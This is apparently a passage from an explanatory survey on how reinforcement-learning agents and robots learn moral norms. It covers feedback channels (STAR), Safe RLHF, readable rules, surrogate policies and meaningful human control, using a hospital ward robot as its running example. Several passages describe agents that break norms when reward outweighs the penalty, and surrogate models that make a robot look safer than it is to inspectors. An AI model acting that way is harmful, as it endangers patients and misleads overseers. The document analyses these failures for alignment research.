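To test STAR, they built a version of Tetris in which agents take turns to place coloured blocks. The agents share the goal of clearing rows, but each also has preferences about which colours lie next to each other. The experiments used two agents, three colours and one source of feedback. Counting a strong preference double, as the experimenters did, each adjacent pair of colours had these values:

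| Adjacent colours | First agent | Second agent | Team total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red and green | +1 | −2 | −1 |
| Green and blue | +2 | +1 | +3 |
| Red and blue | −1 | +2 | +1 |

The team's social code determines how much an agent must respect the other's preferences. A move is unacceptable under the "global" code only if it lowers the team total, and under the "simple" code if it leaves any other agent worse off. Suppose the second agent places a block that creates one new red and blue pair. The global code permits this because the team gains 1, but the simple code forbids it because the first agent loses 1. If the first agent makes the same move, both codes permit it, because the team still gains 1 and the only agent that loses is the one moving.

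Vishwanath and colleagues doubt that examples of this kind are specifically about ethics. Colour preferences are trivial, but the agent learns from the feedback how far it may go against a teammate's preferences in pursuit of its own goals, which is a moral question even when little is at stake. The global code resembles utilitarianism, and the simple code resembles a duty not to harm others.

The experimenters compared four feedback designs:

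- In the parallel design, which is the full STAR system, the agents received effectiveness and permissibility feedback on separate channels.
- In the effectiveness-alone design, they received only the first kind.
- In the social-alone design, they received only the second.
- In the blended design, both kinds arrived on the effectiveness channel, as positive feedback for effective or permissible moves and negative feedback for ineffective or unacceptable ones.

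Each design played the same ten games with the blocks in the same order. The experimenters also calculated the most rows a team could clear using only permissible moves, since a team that obeys the code can't be expected to clear as many rows as one that ignores it.

| Design | Rows cleared | Share of permissible moves |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness-alone | Highest | Low |
| Blended | Close to effectiveness-alone | Low, in most cases similar to effectiveness-alone |
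| Social-alone | Lowest | Highest |
| Parallel | Close to the permissible maximum in the last three games | Improved as the agents learned |

Under the simple code, the effectiveness-alone and blended teams cleared so many more rows than the others that their results didn't fit on the same graph. The blended result is the most informative because those agents received feedback about permissibility throughout, yet broke the code about as often as agents that received none.

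This result supports separate feedback channels, but the experiment compared them with only one way of blending the two. That blend gave both positive and negative feedback to a move that was effective but unacceptable. A blend that penalized unacceptable moves much more heavily might have done better.

For consistency, Alkoby and colleagues had a programmed proxy give the feedback during the games instead of a person. The proxy followed a fixed policy that a human had taught it, so fatigue and changes of mind didn't affect its feedback. The experiment therefore shows that the agents can learn a code from a consistent teacher, but it doesn't show whether a busy colleague would keep the two channels apart.

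### When a person holds the button

In *Learning to Cooperate with Human Evaluative Feedback and Demonstrations* (Verma and Acar, 2022), two agents each controlled a cannon and had to hit a spaceship 160 times to destroy it. In the first 60 of 150 games, a human volunteer pressed a key on seeing the agents cooperate, which added 1 to their reward. Agents trained with some feedback earned more reward through cooperation than agents trained with none, and more feedback improved the results further.

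Verma and Acar had to adjust the game for the volunteer. They slowed it down, and slowed it further after the first press so that the volunteer could reconsider. They added a 1.5-second delay after each kill because the volunteer was slow to release the key, and they provided a pause button for fatigue. A nurse working in a corridor can't slow events down in this way.

Blended feedback worked in this game because the volunteer approved of behaviour that the score already rewarded. Each agent's score was 20 points multiplied by its share of the hits and by 1 minus the difference between the two shares. An even split of the hits gave each agent 10 points, while a split of 80% to 20% gave them 6.4 and 1.6. STAR is meant for cases where following the norm lowers the team's score, and blending failed in those cases.

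Human feedback also depends on what the agent usually does. TAMER and STAR assume that a person has a fixed opinion of each action in each state. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) challenged this in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*. Participants who watched a virtual dog gave more favourable feedback on the same behaviour if the dog had behaved worse before than if it had behaved better.

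They proposed that feedback tells the agent how an action compares with its current policy. In reinforcement learning this quantity is called the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

An action's advantage is its value minus V(s), the value of continuing from state s with the current policy. Suppose the nurse values stopping half a metre from a patient at 3 and the robot's usual behaviour at 2. The advantage is +1, and she praises the robot. A month later the robot normally stops two metres away, which she values at 5. Stopping at half a metre now has an advantage of −2, so she objects, although her values haven't changed. A TAMER model would average the praise and the objection into a mild dislike, which matches neither response.

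Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), doesn't store a model of her opinions. It uses each piece of feedback f to adjust the policy directly:

Δθ = α × f × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ is the policy network's settings, π(a | s) is the probability that the policy picks action a in state s, and ∇ is the direction in which changing the settings raises log π fastest. Praise makes the action more likely, and criticism makes it less likely. Once the robot has learned what she wants, she can stop pressing and the policy stays as it is. But COACH keeps no separate record of what she finds acceptable, so an engineer can examine only the policy.

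STAR's social channel may be less vulnerable to this problem than its effectiveness channel. It is natural to judge a robot's skill against its usual performance, but a rule against pushing past patients should apply equally to clumsy and skilled robots. People may still become stricter once a robot has improved. The Tetris experiment could not detect this because the proxy's standards were fixed.

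### Degrees of wrong

Alkoby and colleagues acknowledge that morality is a matter of degree, since killing someone is worse than stealing a dollar. The filter can't represent that difference. It also leaves the robot with no action to take when every action is unacceptable, as when a patient has collapsed and the robot must either block the doctor's way or push past a visitor. They exclude such cases by assuming that a permissible action always exists. They kept the filter binary for simplicity, to avoid multi-objective optimisation, which trades several goals off against each other, but they suggest that future work could use it.

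Krening's *Q-learning as a model of utilitarianism in a human–machine team* (2023), another study of human-machine teams, does rank the actions, using the Q-value to measure how much good each one does. Cruz, Karimpanal and colleagues report in *Human-aligned reinforcement learning for autonomous agents and robots* (2023) that Krening found the team followed utilitarianism more closely than either the human or the machine did alone. Krening argues that Q-learning produces the utilitarian decision along with a ranking of the other actions, and that it accounts for both the size and the likelihood of rewards.

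In the linen example, suppose squeezing past is worth 4 if all goes well and −50 if the patient falls. With a 10% chance of a fall, its expected value is 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 50 = −1.4, which ranks it below both the longer corridor (1) and waiting (−1). With a 2% chance, its expected value is about 2.9, which makes it the best action. STAR would reject it in both cases once the nurse had marked it unacceptable. Someone who thinks the nurse is objecting to the risk will prefer Krening's model, while STAR's filter will suit those who think patients have a right not to be jostled for the sake of linen.

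Roff (2020), in *Expected Utilitarianism*, sees the fit between reinforcement learning and utilitarianism as a problem. She argues that an agent built to maximise reward reasons as an act utilitarian, judging each act by its consequences, whether or not its designers chose that theory. The usual criticism of act utilitarianism is that it permits a serious wrong to one person if enough others benefit. A model that represents utilitarianism accurately can therefore be a poor account of what a ward team believes.

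In the self-driving study described earlier, *The Ethical Decision Head*, human feedback moved the agent away from utilitarian decisions, so Krening's result also doesn't mean that adding a person generally brings a machine closer to the theory.

### When teammates disagree

STAR needs a team that agrees on what is acceptable, so that one teammate can speak for everyone. If the nurse accepts overtaking and the physiotherapist doesn't, the permissibility model receives contradictory labels for the same action. The robot could reject every action that anyone rejects, but then one strict colleague would set the norm for the whole ward, and in some situations the robot may have no action left.

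One response is to estimate how reliable each adviser is and weight their advice accordingly. Cruz and colleagues describe a method that does this, called CLUE, by Love and colleagues. It suits questions with a right answer, such as which corridor is shorter, but if applied to norms, it would treat the physiotherapist's minority view as a mistake.

Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues (2022) combine different norms without assuming that anyone is mistaken. Their *MORAL*, short for multi-objective reinforced active learning, has two stages. It first uses inverse reinforcement learning to infer a separate reward function from each person's demonstrations. It then looks for weights w that combine these into a single reward. To find them, it shows someone two runs and asks which is better. It assumes that the person prefers run i to run j with probability

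P(i ≻ j | w) = exp(w · r(i)) / [ exp(w · r(i)) + exp(w · r(j)) ]

where r(i) lists the scores that the separate reward functions give to run i.

Suppose the nurse's demonstrations put patients' rest first and a porter's put punctual deliveries first. Run 1 scores 4 on the nurse's reward function and 1 on the porter's, while run 2 scores 2 on the nurse's and 4 on the porter's. The system considers two pairs of weights equally likely, 0.7 for rest and 0.3 for deliveries, or the reverse. With the first pair, run 1 totals 3.1 and run 2 totals 2.6, so the person would choose run 1 with probability 0.62. With the second pair, the totals are 1.9 and 3.4, and the probability of choosing run 1 is 0.18. If the person chooses run 1, the probability of the first pair rises from 0.5 to 0.62 / (0.62 + 0.18), or about 0.77. The average weight on rest rises from 0.5 to 0.61, and the agent trains on the combined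 reward with that weight. The system chooses its questions so that either answer would rule out many of the remaining weights.

An engineer can inspect the separate reward functions and the weights to see how much each colleague's norm counts. But whoever answers the questions decides the dispute between the nurse and the porter. Peschl and colleagues tested the method in small simulated worlds with programmed preferences, so they did not have to settle who that person should be. The weighted sum also has the same weakness as blended feedback in the linen example, because a large gain by the porter's standard can outweigh a serious breach of the nurse's.

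Combining the rewards before training avoids a problem that arises when each norm has its own Q-values and they vote at every step. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) shows this with moral theories instead of people. An agent can lie to a guard and then push a large man. Under utilitarianism, pushing the man is good and the lie doesn't matter. Under deontology, the ethics of duties, the lie is bad and the push is much worse. The utilitarian Q-value for lying is high because Q-learning assumes that utilitarianism will also choose the next action. So the agent lies, but deontology wins the second vote and the man is not pushed. The result is a pointless lie that neither theory supports, a problem called the illusion of control. The same could happen with colleagues on a ward if one wins the vote to enter the day room and another wins the vote to turn round once the patients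 are awake.

### From Tetris to language models

Developers of language models also have to balance usefulness against permissibility. A person comparing two chatbot answers may prefer one because it is more helpful or because it is less harmful, and a single preference doesn't show which.

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) separated the two in *Safe RLHF*. They asked annotators to compare answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and trained two models on the results. The reward model R scores helpfulness. The cost model C scores harm, with positive numbers for harmful answers and negative numbers for safe ones. Training then looks for the policy that maximises the average of R while keeping the average of C at or below zero:

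max over π, min over λ ≥ 0 of: E[R] − λ × E[C]

E is the average over the policy's answers. At any moment this is a blended score, but the weight λ changes during training, rising while the answers are too harmful on average and falling when they are safe. This solves part of the problem in the linen example, where someone had to choose the weight in advance. After three rounds, the share of harmful answers on the researchers' test set fell from 53% for the original model, Alpaca-7B, to 2.5%.

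However, the limit applies to the average cost. If 99 answers have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of +50, the average is −0.49 and the policy passes. STAR's filter would have rejected the harmful answer if its model had classified that answer as harmful. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by penalising violations on each prompt separately, so extra caution on one question can't make up for a harmful answer to another.

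An average measured on a sample can also look safe by chance. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) keeps the separate reward and cost models but trains the policy against a deliberately pessimistic version of the limit. The trained policy must then pass a statistical safety test. The guarantee covers only the cost model's scores, so a policy can pass and still be harmful if the cost model has learned the wrong norm.

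In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), OpenAI researchers score each answer for helpfulness and for safety, then multiply the two scores. An answer with a helpfulness of 1 and a safety of 0 gets 0, while an answer with a helpfulness of 0.6 and a safety of 1 gets 0.6. A serious violation therefore works like a veto, as in STAR, but the safety score can also fall between 0 and 1. The researchers report that this training made models safer and more helpful than training them to either comply or refuse, with the largest safety gains on questions that have both harmless and dangerous uses.

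All of these language-model methods use the separate scores to train the policy but not to filter its answers afterwards, whereas STAR checks every action against its permissibility model before acting. Because the trained language model can answer without the cost model, an engineer who examines the cost model learns what the training penalised but still has to find out what the policy learned from it.

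## Norms stored in a form people can read

If a robot stored its norms as readable rules and consulted them whenever it acted, engineers would have less to work out after training. Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) argued for this in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, in reply to the suggestion that inverse reinforcement learning could guarantee ethical machines. They favour a hybrid system with explicit norms, because they consider such norms necessary for people and machines to coordinate and to reason about morality together.

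One of their criticisms is that people find learned reward functions hard to understand and correct. Suppose the ward robot's reward function gives driving through the day room a weight of −0.4. The nurse can't tell whether changing this to −0.6 would keep the robot out or only make it enter less often.

Arnold and colleagues also argue that norms extend over time. Suppose that after waking a patient at night, a robot should stay quiet until the patient is asleep again. The norm doesn't apply if the patient was already up reading, although the camera image may look the same. An ordinary reward function scores the current state and action, so it can't distinguish the two cases unless designers have included the earlier event in the state, which requires knowing in advance which events matter. Moral judgement also depends on counterfactuals, such as whether the robot could have stopped in time.

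### Inferring a rule from behaviour

Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, infer rules from demonstrations instead of rewards. They write the rules in linear temporal logic, which adds four operators to ordinary logic:

- G p: p is true now and at every later step
- F p: p is true now or at some later step
- X p: p is true at the next step
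- p U q: p stays true until q becomes true

The night-time norm then becomes

G ( wakesPatient → X ( quiet U asleep ) )

In words: at all times, if the robot wakes a patient, it is quiet from the next step until the patient is asleep.

The paper uses a violation cost to judge how well a rule explains a demonstration. This is the smallest number of time steps that must be deleted for the rest to satisfy the rule, with later steps counting for less. For the simpler rule G quiet ("always be quiet") and a discount of 0.9, a demonstrator who is noisy only at steps 2 and 5 has a violation cost of 0.9² + 0.9⁵ = 1.40. A robot that acts at random and is noisy half the time has an expected violation cost of 5. The difference suggests that the demonstrator was trying to be quiet. A rule that is always true would give both a violation cost of 0, so it wouldn't help explain the demonstration.

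The program starts with 100 candidate rules and recombines and alters them for 50 generations. It looks for rules where no other candidate both fits better and uses fewer symbols.

Kasenberg and Scheutz found that the rule a program learns can depend on whether it scores what happened or what the demonstrator did. In one test, the demonstrator kept trying to reach a good state, but each attempt had a 1% chance of success. When the program scored the states, 18 of 20 runs produced a rule that nothing could satisfy. When it scored the actions, all 20 runs found the correct rule, "always be in the good state". This matters for ethics because people who try to help and fail are still following a norm.

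The other test used a simulated vacuum cleaner that followed the rule

G ( (X vacuum) U roomClean )

which means "always keep vacuuming until the room is clean". All 20 runs found the shorter rule "the room is always clean", and none recovered the original. Kasenberg and Scheutz think the shorter rule arguably describes the behaviour better, since it is simpler and leads to the same actions. But a robot could also keep a room clean by keeping people out of it, which is not what the original rule requires. A rule can therefore be readable and fit every demonstration without being the norm that the demonstrator followed.

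The method is also slow. Scoring by actions took about nine hours for the vacuum cleaner's world, which has only 77 states. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that a reward function could represent the rules in both tests and that inverse reinforcement learning would probably find it faster, so the experiments don't test the argument about time. They suggest that the learner could pose new situations for the demonstrator to act in. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) pursues a related idea.

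### Seeing which policy is in control

The Pac-Man system described earlier switches between a norm-following and a reward-seeking policy. It keeps less of the norm in readable form, but a person can see when it is using the norm-following policy. In *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration*, which describes the system, Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018) took the demonstrations from a trained computer player rather than from people. They trained the player with a penalty of 1,000 points for eating a ghost, then made 3% of its moves random to imitate human error.

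Over 100 games, the reward-seeking policy averaged 1,676 points. The norm-following policy averaged 1,269 points and ate 0.03 ghosts per game. The highest possible score without eating ghosts was 1,370.

The selector that switches between the two policies is a contextual bandit, an algorithm that learns from experience which of several options pays best in a given situation. Its only information about the situation is the distance to the nearest "scared" ghost, meaning one that Pac-Man can eat. The payoff for each choice is

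λ × [ r_C + γ V_C(s′) ] + (1 − λ) × [ r_R + γ V_R(s′) ]

Here r_C is the inferred reward and r_R is the game reward. V_C(s′) and V_R(s′) are the values of the next state under the norm-following and reward-seeking policies. The designer sets λ, the weight on the norm.

With moderate values of λ, the selector learned to use the reward-seeking policy until Pac-Man swallows a capsule that makes the ghosts edible, and then the norm-following policy until the effect wears off. This makes sense because Pac-Man can break the norm only while a ghost is edible.

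The agent ate many ghosts when λ was 0.215 or less and almost none when it was above 0.22. A rough calculation helps explain the sudden change. With the inferred weights rescaled to match the game's points, eating a ghost loses about 930 points under the norm and earns 200 in the game. Ignoring later rewards, the agent gains by eating a ghost if 200 × (1 − λ) is more than 930 × λ, or when λ is below about 0.18. The norm is therefore a penalty that game points can outweigh, as in the blended feedback that Alkoby and colleagues tested, and if a designer sets λ slightly too low, the agent eats as many ghosts as it can.

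An inspector can see which policy is in control, but Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that the policies may not be readable. On the ward, a log might show that the norm-following policy took over whenever a person was near, even if that policy gives way only when it detects a gown.

### Checking actions against written norms

*Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Neufeld, 2023) adds a normative supervisor, a module that checks actions before the agent takes them. It resembles the social filter in STAR, except that it applies written norms instead of a model learned from feedback. The norms are written in a defeasible deontic logic, a logic of obligations and permissions in which exceptions can override a rule. In each state, a theorem prover works out which actions comply, and the supervisor removes the rest. If none complies, the supervisor recommends the "lesser evil".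 STAR excludes cases like that of the collapsed patient, but with this supervisor the ward robot would still have an action to take in them.

Neufeld argues that linear temporal logic is too limited for this kind of reasoning. Even ranking the norms may not settle a conflict. In Isaac Asimov's story *Runaround*, a robot must put obeying orders above protecting itself, but a weak order and an unusually strong instruction to protect itself balance out, and it keeps circling its target.

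A second method trains the agent with a penalty for breaking the written norms. In experiments with simple computer games, Neufeld found that both methods were effective but had flaws, and that they worked best together. Someone still has to supply the norms and decide which take priority. *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution* describes a method intended to learn from behaviour how people resolve conflicts between norms, but tests it only in a simple grid world.

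### A policy in the form of a tree

In all of these systems, much of the behavior can still come from an opaque policy. Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024) make the whole policy readable in *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*. Their interpretable discrete control tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the situation and ends at a leaf that determines the action.

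Ordinary decision trees are hard to train by reinforcement learning, because a small change to a question usually changes nothing and occasionally changes everything. The researchers therefore start with soft decision nodes, which answer with a number between 0 and 1:

y = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(w · x − b)))

Here x is the list of inputs, w is their weights, b is a threshold and α sets how sharp the decision is. Suppose a node in the ward robot gives "patient ahead" a weight of 0.9 and "delivery late" a weight of 0.2, with b = 0.5 and α = 5. If there is a patient ahead and the delivery is on time, y = 1 / (1 + e⁻²) = 0.88. The robot's decision then comes 88% from one branch and 12% from the other.

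Such mixtures are hard for people to follow, so the method makes each node crisp. The node keeps a single input, such as "patient ahead", and outputs yes or no. During training, the robot acts on the crisp output, while the algorithm uses the soft formula to calculate how to adjust the weights.

Each leaf of the tree holds probabilities for actions such as "get an onion", and training penalises leaves that spread their probability over many actions. Paleja and colleagues also tried trees with one fixed action per leaf, but these performed worse.

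Large trees are easier to train but harder to read, so the researchers train a large tree and then prune it. They remove tests whose results follow from earlier ones. For example, if one node has established that a patient is within two metres, a later test of whether the patient is within three is redundant. They also remove branches for impossible values, such as a robot carrying six sacks when it has room for four. Pruning doesn't change the tree's behaviour. After pruning, the two trees in their experiments had two and three leaves.

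After a game, a human teammate can edit the tree on a screen by adding or removing questions and changing the inputs, actions and probabilities. A nurse who found the question "gown ahead?" could replace it with "person ahead?", if the robot had such an input.

Paleja and colleagues tested the trees in a cooking game in which two players make and deliver soup. In simulations with the partners they had trained with, the trees scored lower than neural networks:

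| Kitchen | Tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Players must pass items across a barrier | 315 | 403 |
| Players can cooperate or work alone | 171 | 295 |

The form of the policy may not explain the whole difference, because each tree trained together with one other agent, while the networks trained with a varied population of partners. The networks also could have done better, since a simple cooperative strategy that the researchers programmed by hand scored 408 in the second kitchen. The researchers then tested whether editing the trees helps a team improve, in a study with 50 people.

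### Fitting a readable model afterwards

Engineers can avoid this loss of performance by keeping the neural network and fitting a surrogate policy to it. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) do this in *ReShap*. They let a trained policy play 1,000 episodes, record its action in every state, and fit a decision tree or a simple equation to the records. They then measure fidelity:

fidelity = states in which surrogate and policy choose the same action / all states tested

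A high fidelity score can be misleading. Suppose an engineer records 10,000 states from the ward robot. In 9,900 the way is clear and the robot drives on. In the other 100 a patient is in the way and the robot stops. A surrogate with the single rule "drive on" has a fidelity of 9,900 / 10,000, or 99%, but it is wrong in all 100 states that matter morally. An engineer who relied on it would conclude that the robot never gives way. Checking 50 states at random might not reveal the mistake, because there is a 60% chance that none of them includes a patient.

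The opposite mistake, where the surrogate looks safer than the robot, is more dangerous. Suppose the robot meets nobody in 9,000 states, stops for patients in gowns in 900, and drives at patients in ordinary clothes in 100. A surrogate that can only test whether someone is ahead will learn to stop for everyone, since that matches the robot in 900 of the 1,000 states with a patient. Its fidelity is again 99%, and the engineer would approve a robot that endangers patients.

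Measuring fidelity separately for encounters with patients in ordinary clothes would reveal the second surrogate's flaw, but only if the engineer had thought to test for clothing. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues, 2026) extracts logical rules from trained policies and measures how well the rules match the policies' behaviour for each action. A separate fidelity figure for stopping would reveal the flaw in the "drive on" surrogate even if nobody had sorted the states by moral importance.

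Fidelity can also be a poor guide to performance. In a game about landing a spacecraft, Qian and colleagues found that a tree agreed with one policy in 78.0% of states but earned only 45.6% of its reward, while a simple equation agreed in 73.0% of states and earned 198.4% of the policy's reward. They therefore treat reward as the main measure. On the ward, measuring reward would reveal moral errors only if the reward already reflected the norm.

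*So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli, 2025) describes a method for making the surrogate most accurate on important decisions. The method rewards the surrogate for choosing actions expected to do much better than the original policy's usual behaviour, and penalises it for departing from that policy. They tested it on a trading agent, which makes most of its profit in a few moments. The surrogate revealed a simple rule: buy when buyers want more of the asset than sellers are offering, and sell in the opposite case.

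This method may miss what is morally important, because it calculates the advantage from the original policy's own values. If the ward robot has learned to ignore patients in ordinary clothes, stopping for one has no advantage by those values, so the fitting procedure gives that encounter no extra weight.

### Performance, inputs and unforeseen cases

Engineers can also run the surrogate in place of the network, which removes the question of fidelity but may bring back the loss of performance. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, compared networks with trees fitted to them:

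| Task | Network's reward | Tree's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 500 | 488 |
| Swimming | 355 | 355 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 149 | 233 |
| Walking on two legs | 3,917 | 1,815 |
| Running | 8,898 | 5,023 |

The loss in performance thus depends on the task, and in some tasks there is none. But these trees could have up to 1,024 leaves, far too many for a person to follow. Pruning reduced the pole-balancing tree to six leaves without hurting its performance, though in most tasks the reward fell sharply when pruning went beyond a certain point. A hospital might accept a robot that makes slower deliveries if it can check the robot's rules, but it probably would not accept one that falls over.

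Whether a rule is readable also depends on the inputs that designers provide. In the Pac-Man study, the inferred reward function had only four features, including the number of ghosts eaten, so the designers had already supplied the concept behind the norm. When Qian and colleagues let a network extract the features from game images instead, they got questions such as "is feature 13 at most 0.81?", which nobody can interpret.

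Even a meaningful name may be inaccurate. The ward robot's rule might mention "patient ahead" while the network that detects patients responds to hospital gowns. The stored norm would then be correct, but the robot would still run into patients who aren't wearing them. Defenders of readable norms can reply that the remaining problem is smaller, because engineers can test the detector on photographs of patients in ordinary clothes, or examine that network directly, without understanding the rest of the policy.

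Rules also fail in situations that their writers didn't foresee. A robot that must be quiet until a patient is asleep shouldn't stay quiet if the patient has a seizure. Arnold and Scheutz argue in *Understanding the spirit of a norm* that a rigid interpretation often can't capture a norm's spirit. They also consider purely data-driven methods, such as reinforcement learning, inadequate for this. With a written rule, a nurse may at least notice the gap before the robot meets such a case, and can then add an exception.

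Engineers would then have to protect that exception when they simplify the rules. Ringer and Tokic's best pruning method removes the branches that the agent uses least. They found that some rarely used branches are crucial to the reward, so the method tests the tree after each cut and rejects the cut if the reward drops too far. On the ward, if the reward measured only deliveries, the method would remove the branch for seizures, because the reward would not drop far enough to reject the cut.

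## Moral decisions left to the human member of the team

The ward robot could call the nurse and let her decide, instead of relying on a written exception for seizures. If it did this in every morally sensitive case, it would only have to recognise that a moral question had come up, not learn how she weighs one patient's rest against another's medicine.

This approach also keeps a person responsible, which its supporters discuss as "meaningful human control." The term comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where critics feared that nobody would be held responsible for a war crime committed by a machine. It has no agreed definition, but the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two influential conditions. "Tracking" requires the system to respond to people's moral reasons. "Tracing" requires at least one person who designed the system or works with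 it to have a proper moral understanding of what it does. A robot that gives way to gowns fails the tracking condition, because the nurse's reason for stopping is the patient. Neither condition requires the nurse to approve every action.

Building on patterns that van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2020), in *Allocation of moral decision-making in human-agent teams*, had proposed, a later study by van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, compared three team designs:

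- In decision support, the machine gives advice and the person makes every decision.
- In dynamic task allocation, the machine keeps ordinary decisions and passes sensitive ones to the person, who can change the allocation.
- In supervised autonomy, the machine asks people about their values beforehand and then makes every decision itself. The people watch, and can correct the values only for the next round.

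Decision support does not need an explicit model of moral values. Dynamic task allocation needs one good enough for the machine to recognize moral questions, and supervised autonomy needs one good enough for the machine to answer them.

### Seven professionals and too few beds

The 2021 study put seven health professionals in charge of a simulated hospital during a pandemic. In each round they had to send each of 16 patients to intensive care, to a ward or home. There were too few beds, and patients got worse while they waited. The professionals worked alone first and then with each design, thinking aloud, and the researchers interviewed them about control and explanations.

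In the last two designs, the agent gave each patient 3 points for severe symptoms, 2 for average and 1 for mild. It then added or subtracted 0.25 for each of four social factors, such as age and profession, if the professional had said the factor should count. A score of 2.5 meant intensive care. A patient with average symptoms could therefore be assigned to intensive care because of two favoured traits, if the other factors didn't count.

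Under dynamic allocation, the agent handed the choice to the human when two patients had the same score and only one bed was left. But if a professional had given priority to people under 60, two equally ill patients aged 50 and 70 would differ by 0.5 points, and the agent would keep the decision, although many people would consider it a moral one too.

Five of the seven participants ranked decision support first, mainly because it left every decision to them. Yet many changed their minds when the advice differed from their own view. One said that "all those other doctors probably know best", although the advice came from the judgements of ten non-experts. With dynamic allocation, most found it hard to keep an overview, because every bed the agent filled was one fewer for their own patients. They all valued being able to overrule the agent. Supervised autonomy made all of them uncomfortable.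 The agent was applying values they had given it, but none of them felt this gave them control, and they didn't feel responsible for its decisions.

Participants hardly used the explanations during the task, though afterwards they called them useful. One said, "If I read one explanation, I miss out on three other patients."

In *Measuring meaningful human control in human–AI teaming*, Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) repeated the task with 21 people from outside medicine and varied the order of the designs. A medical expert had judged which decisions followed the triage guidelines. Teams followed the guidelines most often under dynamic allocation, then under decision support. Teams under supervised autonomy did no better than people working alone. But participants' ratings of their own control did not differ significantly between the designs, so such ratings are weak evidence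 of how much control people actually have.

The study also casts doubt on asking people about their values beforehand. Participants' answers about age, gender, marital status and profession had no relation to their triage decisions, even when they worked alone. Van den Bosch and colleagues mainly blame their questionnaire, which did not evoke the emotions of a real choice. Still, an agent that applied those answers would not have decided as the participants did.

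### Two firefighting agents

Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025), in *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, studied dynamic allocation in more detail. Each of the 72 participants supervised an agent that searched a burning building for victims, in a simulation based on the Rotterdam Fire Brigade's work with its robot. Each team had to decide whether to switch from rescue to fighting the fire, whether to extinguish or evacuate first, and whether to send in firefighters, either to find the source of the fire or to reach a critically injured victim.

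The researchers had asked 54 people to rate the moral sensitivity of such decisions from 0 to 6, and fitted a formula to the ratings for each kind of decision. For sending firefighters to a critically injured victim, the formula was

M = 6.47 − 0.050 × R − 1.91 × T − 0.48 × D

R is the number of minutes before the building may collapse. T is 1 if the temperature is below a safety threshold and 0 otherwise. D is 1 if the victim is close to the source of the fire and 0 otherwise. With 40 minutes left, a high temperature and a victim far from the source of the fire, M = 6.47 − 2.00 = 4.47.

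The researchers also asked survey respondents how comfortable they would be if a machine decided. On average, respondents became uncomfortable at a sensitivity of 4.2. The researchers then built one agent that handed decisions to the human above a sensitivity of 3.5 and another that did so only above 5.0. The first agent would hand over the decision in the example, while the second would keep it until 29 minutes were left.

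Participants worked with both agents and could always take a decision back or hand one over. Every message described the situation, the options, the allocation and the predicted sensitivity. One group saw nothing more. A second group also saw how much each feature had contributed to the prediction, and a third saw possible good and bad consequences of each option, which the researchers had written in advance.

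The researchers used questionnaires to measure trust in the agent's competence and trust in its morality. They measured agreement by the share of allocations that participants left unchanged and by participants' own ratings. The score for meaningful human control was the lowest of five measures, each scaled from 0 to 1: experienced control, awareness of the situation, understanding of the agent, correct interventions, and a sense of moral responsibility. A participant who is fully aware of the situation can therefore still score low by often failing to step in when needed, or by stepping in when not needed.

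| | Hands over above 3.5 | Hands over above 5.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions given to the person | 71% | 19% |
| Trust in morality (0–7) | 5.81 | 5.44 |
| Trust in competence (0–7) | 5.92 | 5.65 |
| Meaningful human control | 51% | 47% |

The agents' differences in moral trust and control were statistically significant, but the difference in competence trust was not. Participants also agreed more with the less autonomous agent. Only 53% noticed that the agents differed. Of those, 58% preferred the less autonomous agent and 29% preferred the more autonomous one.

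The scoring partly explains the gap in control. With the more autonomous agent, participants lost points if they failed to take back decisions with a sensitivity of 4.2 or more. The less autonomous agent had already handed those over, so participants could get full marks for intervention by doing nothing. A more informative result is that participants took back, on average, only 27% of the sensitive decisions that the more autonomous agent had kept.

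Participants who saw possible consequences took decisions back from the agent more often than the other two groups. With the more autonomous agent, this difference grew as decisions became more sensitive. Neither added explanation had a significant effect on trust or on the control score. Verhagen and colleagues conclude that people accept more moral responsibility when they see what could happen. The share of victims rescued did not differ between the conditions, so the study doesn't show that these participants made better decisions.

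Verhagen acknowledges in the dissertation *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming* (2026) that these experiments used lay people, simplified agents and teams of only one person and one machine. In a follow-up with a physical robot, the operator chose among three destinations and identified victims, while the robot drove itself. In a trial with four people, the self-driving robot crashed less than one they steered by joystick (a median of 0.5 crashes against 3) but explored fewer rooms. The trial tested this division of labour, but not whether a robot can tell which decisions are moral.

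### Learning which cases are sensitive

A robot that leaves moral decisions to a human must still learn a norm, because somebody's standard has to determine which cases count as sensitive. In the firefighting study, that standard came from survey ratings and the features the researchers included. The ward robot might learn it from the nurse's reactions and could repeat its earlier mistake. If it calls her only when it detects a gown, it will treat a patient in ordinary clothes as a routine obstacle.

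Suppose the robot makes 1,000 decisions in a week, 50 of them morally sensitive. It hands over 80, of which 40 are sensitive.

| | Sensitive | Ordinary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handed to the nurse | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Kept by the robot | 10 | 910 | 920 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

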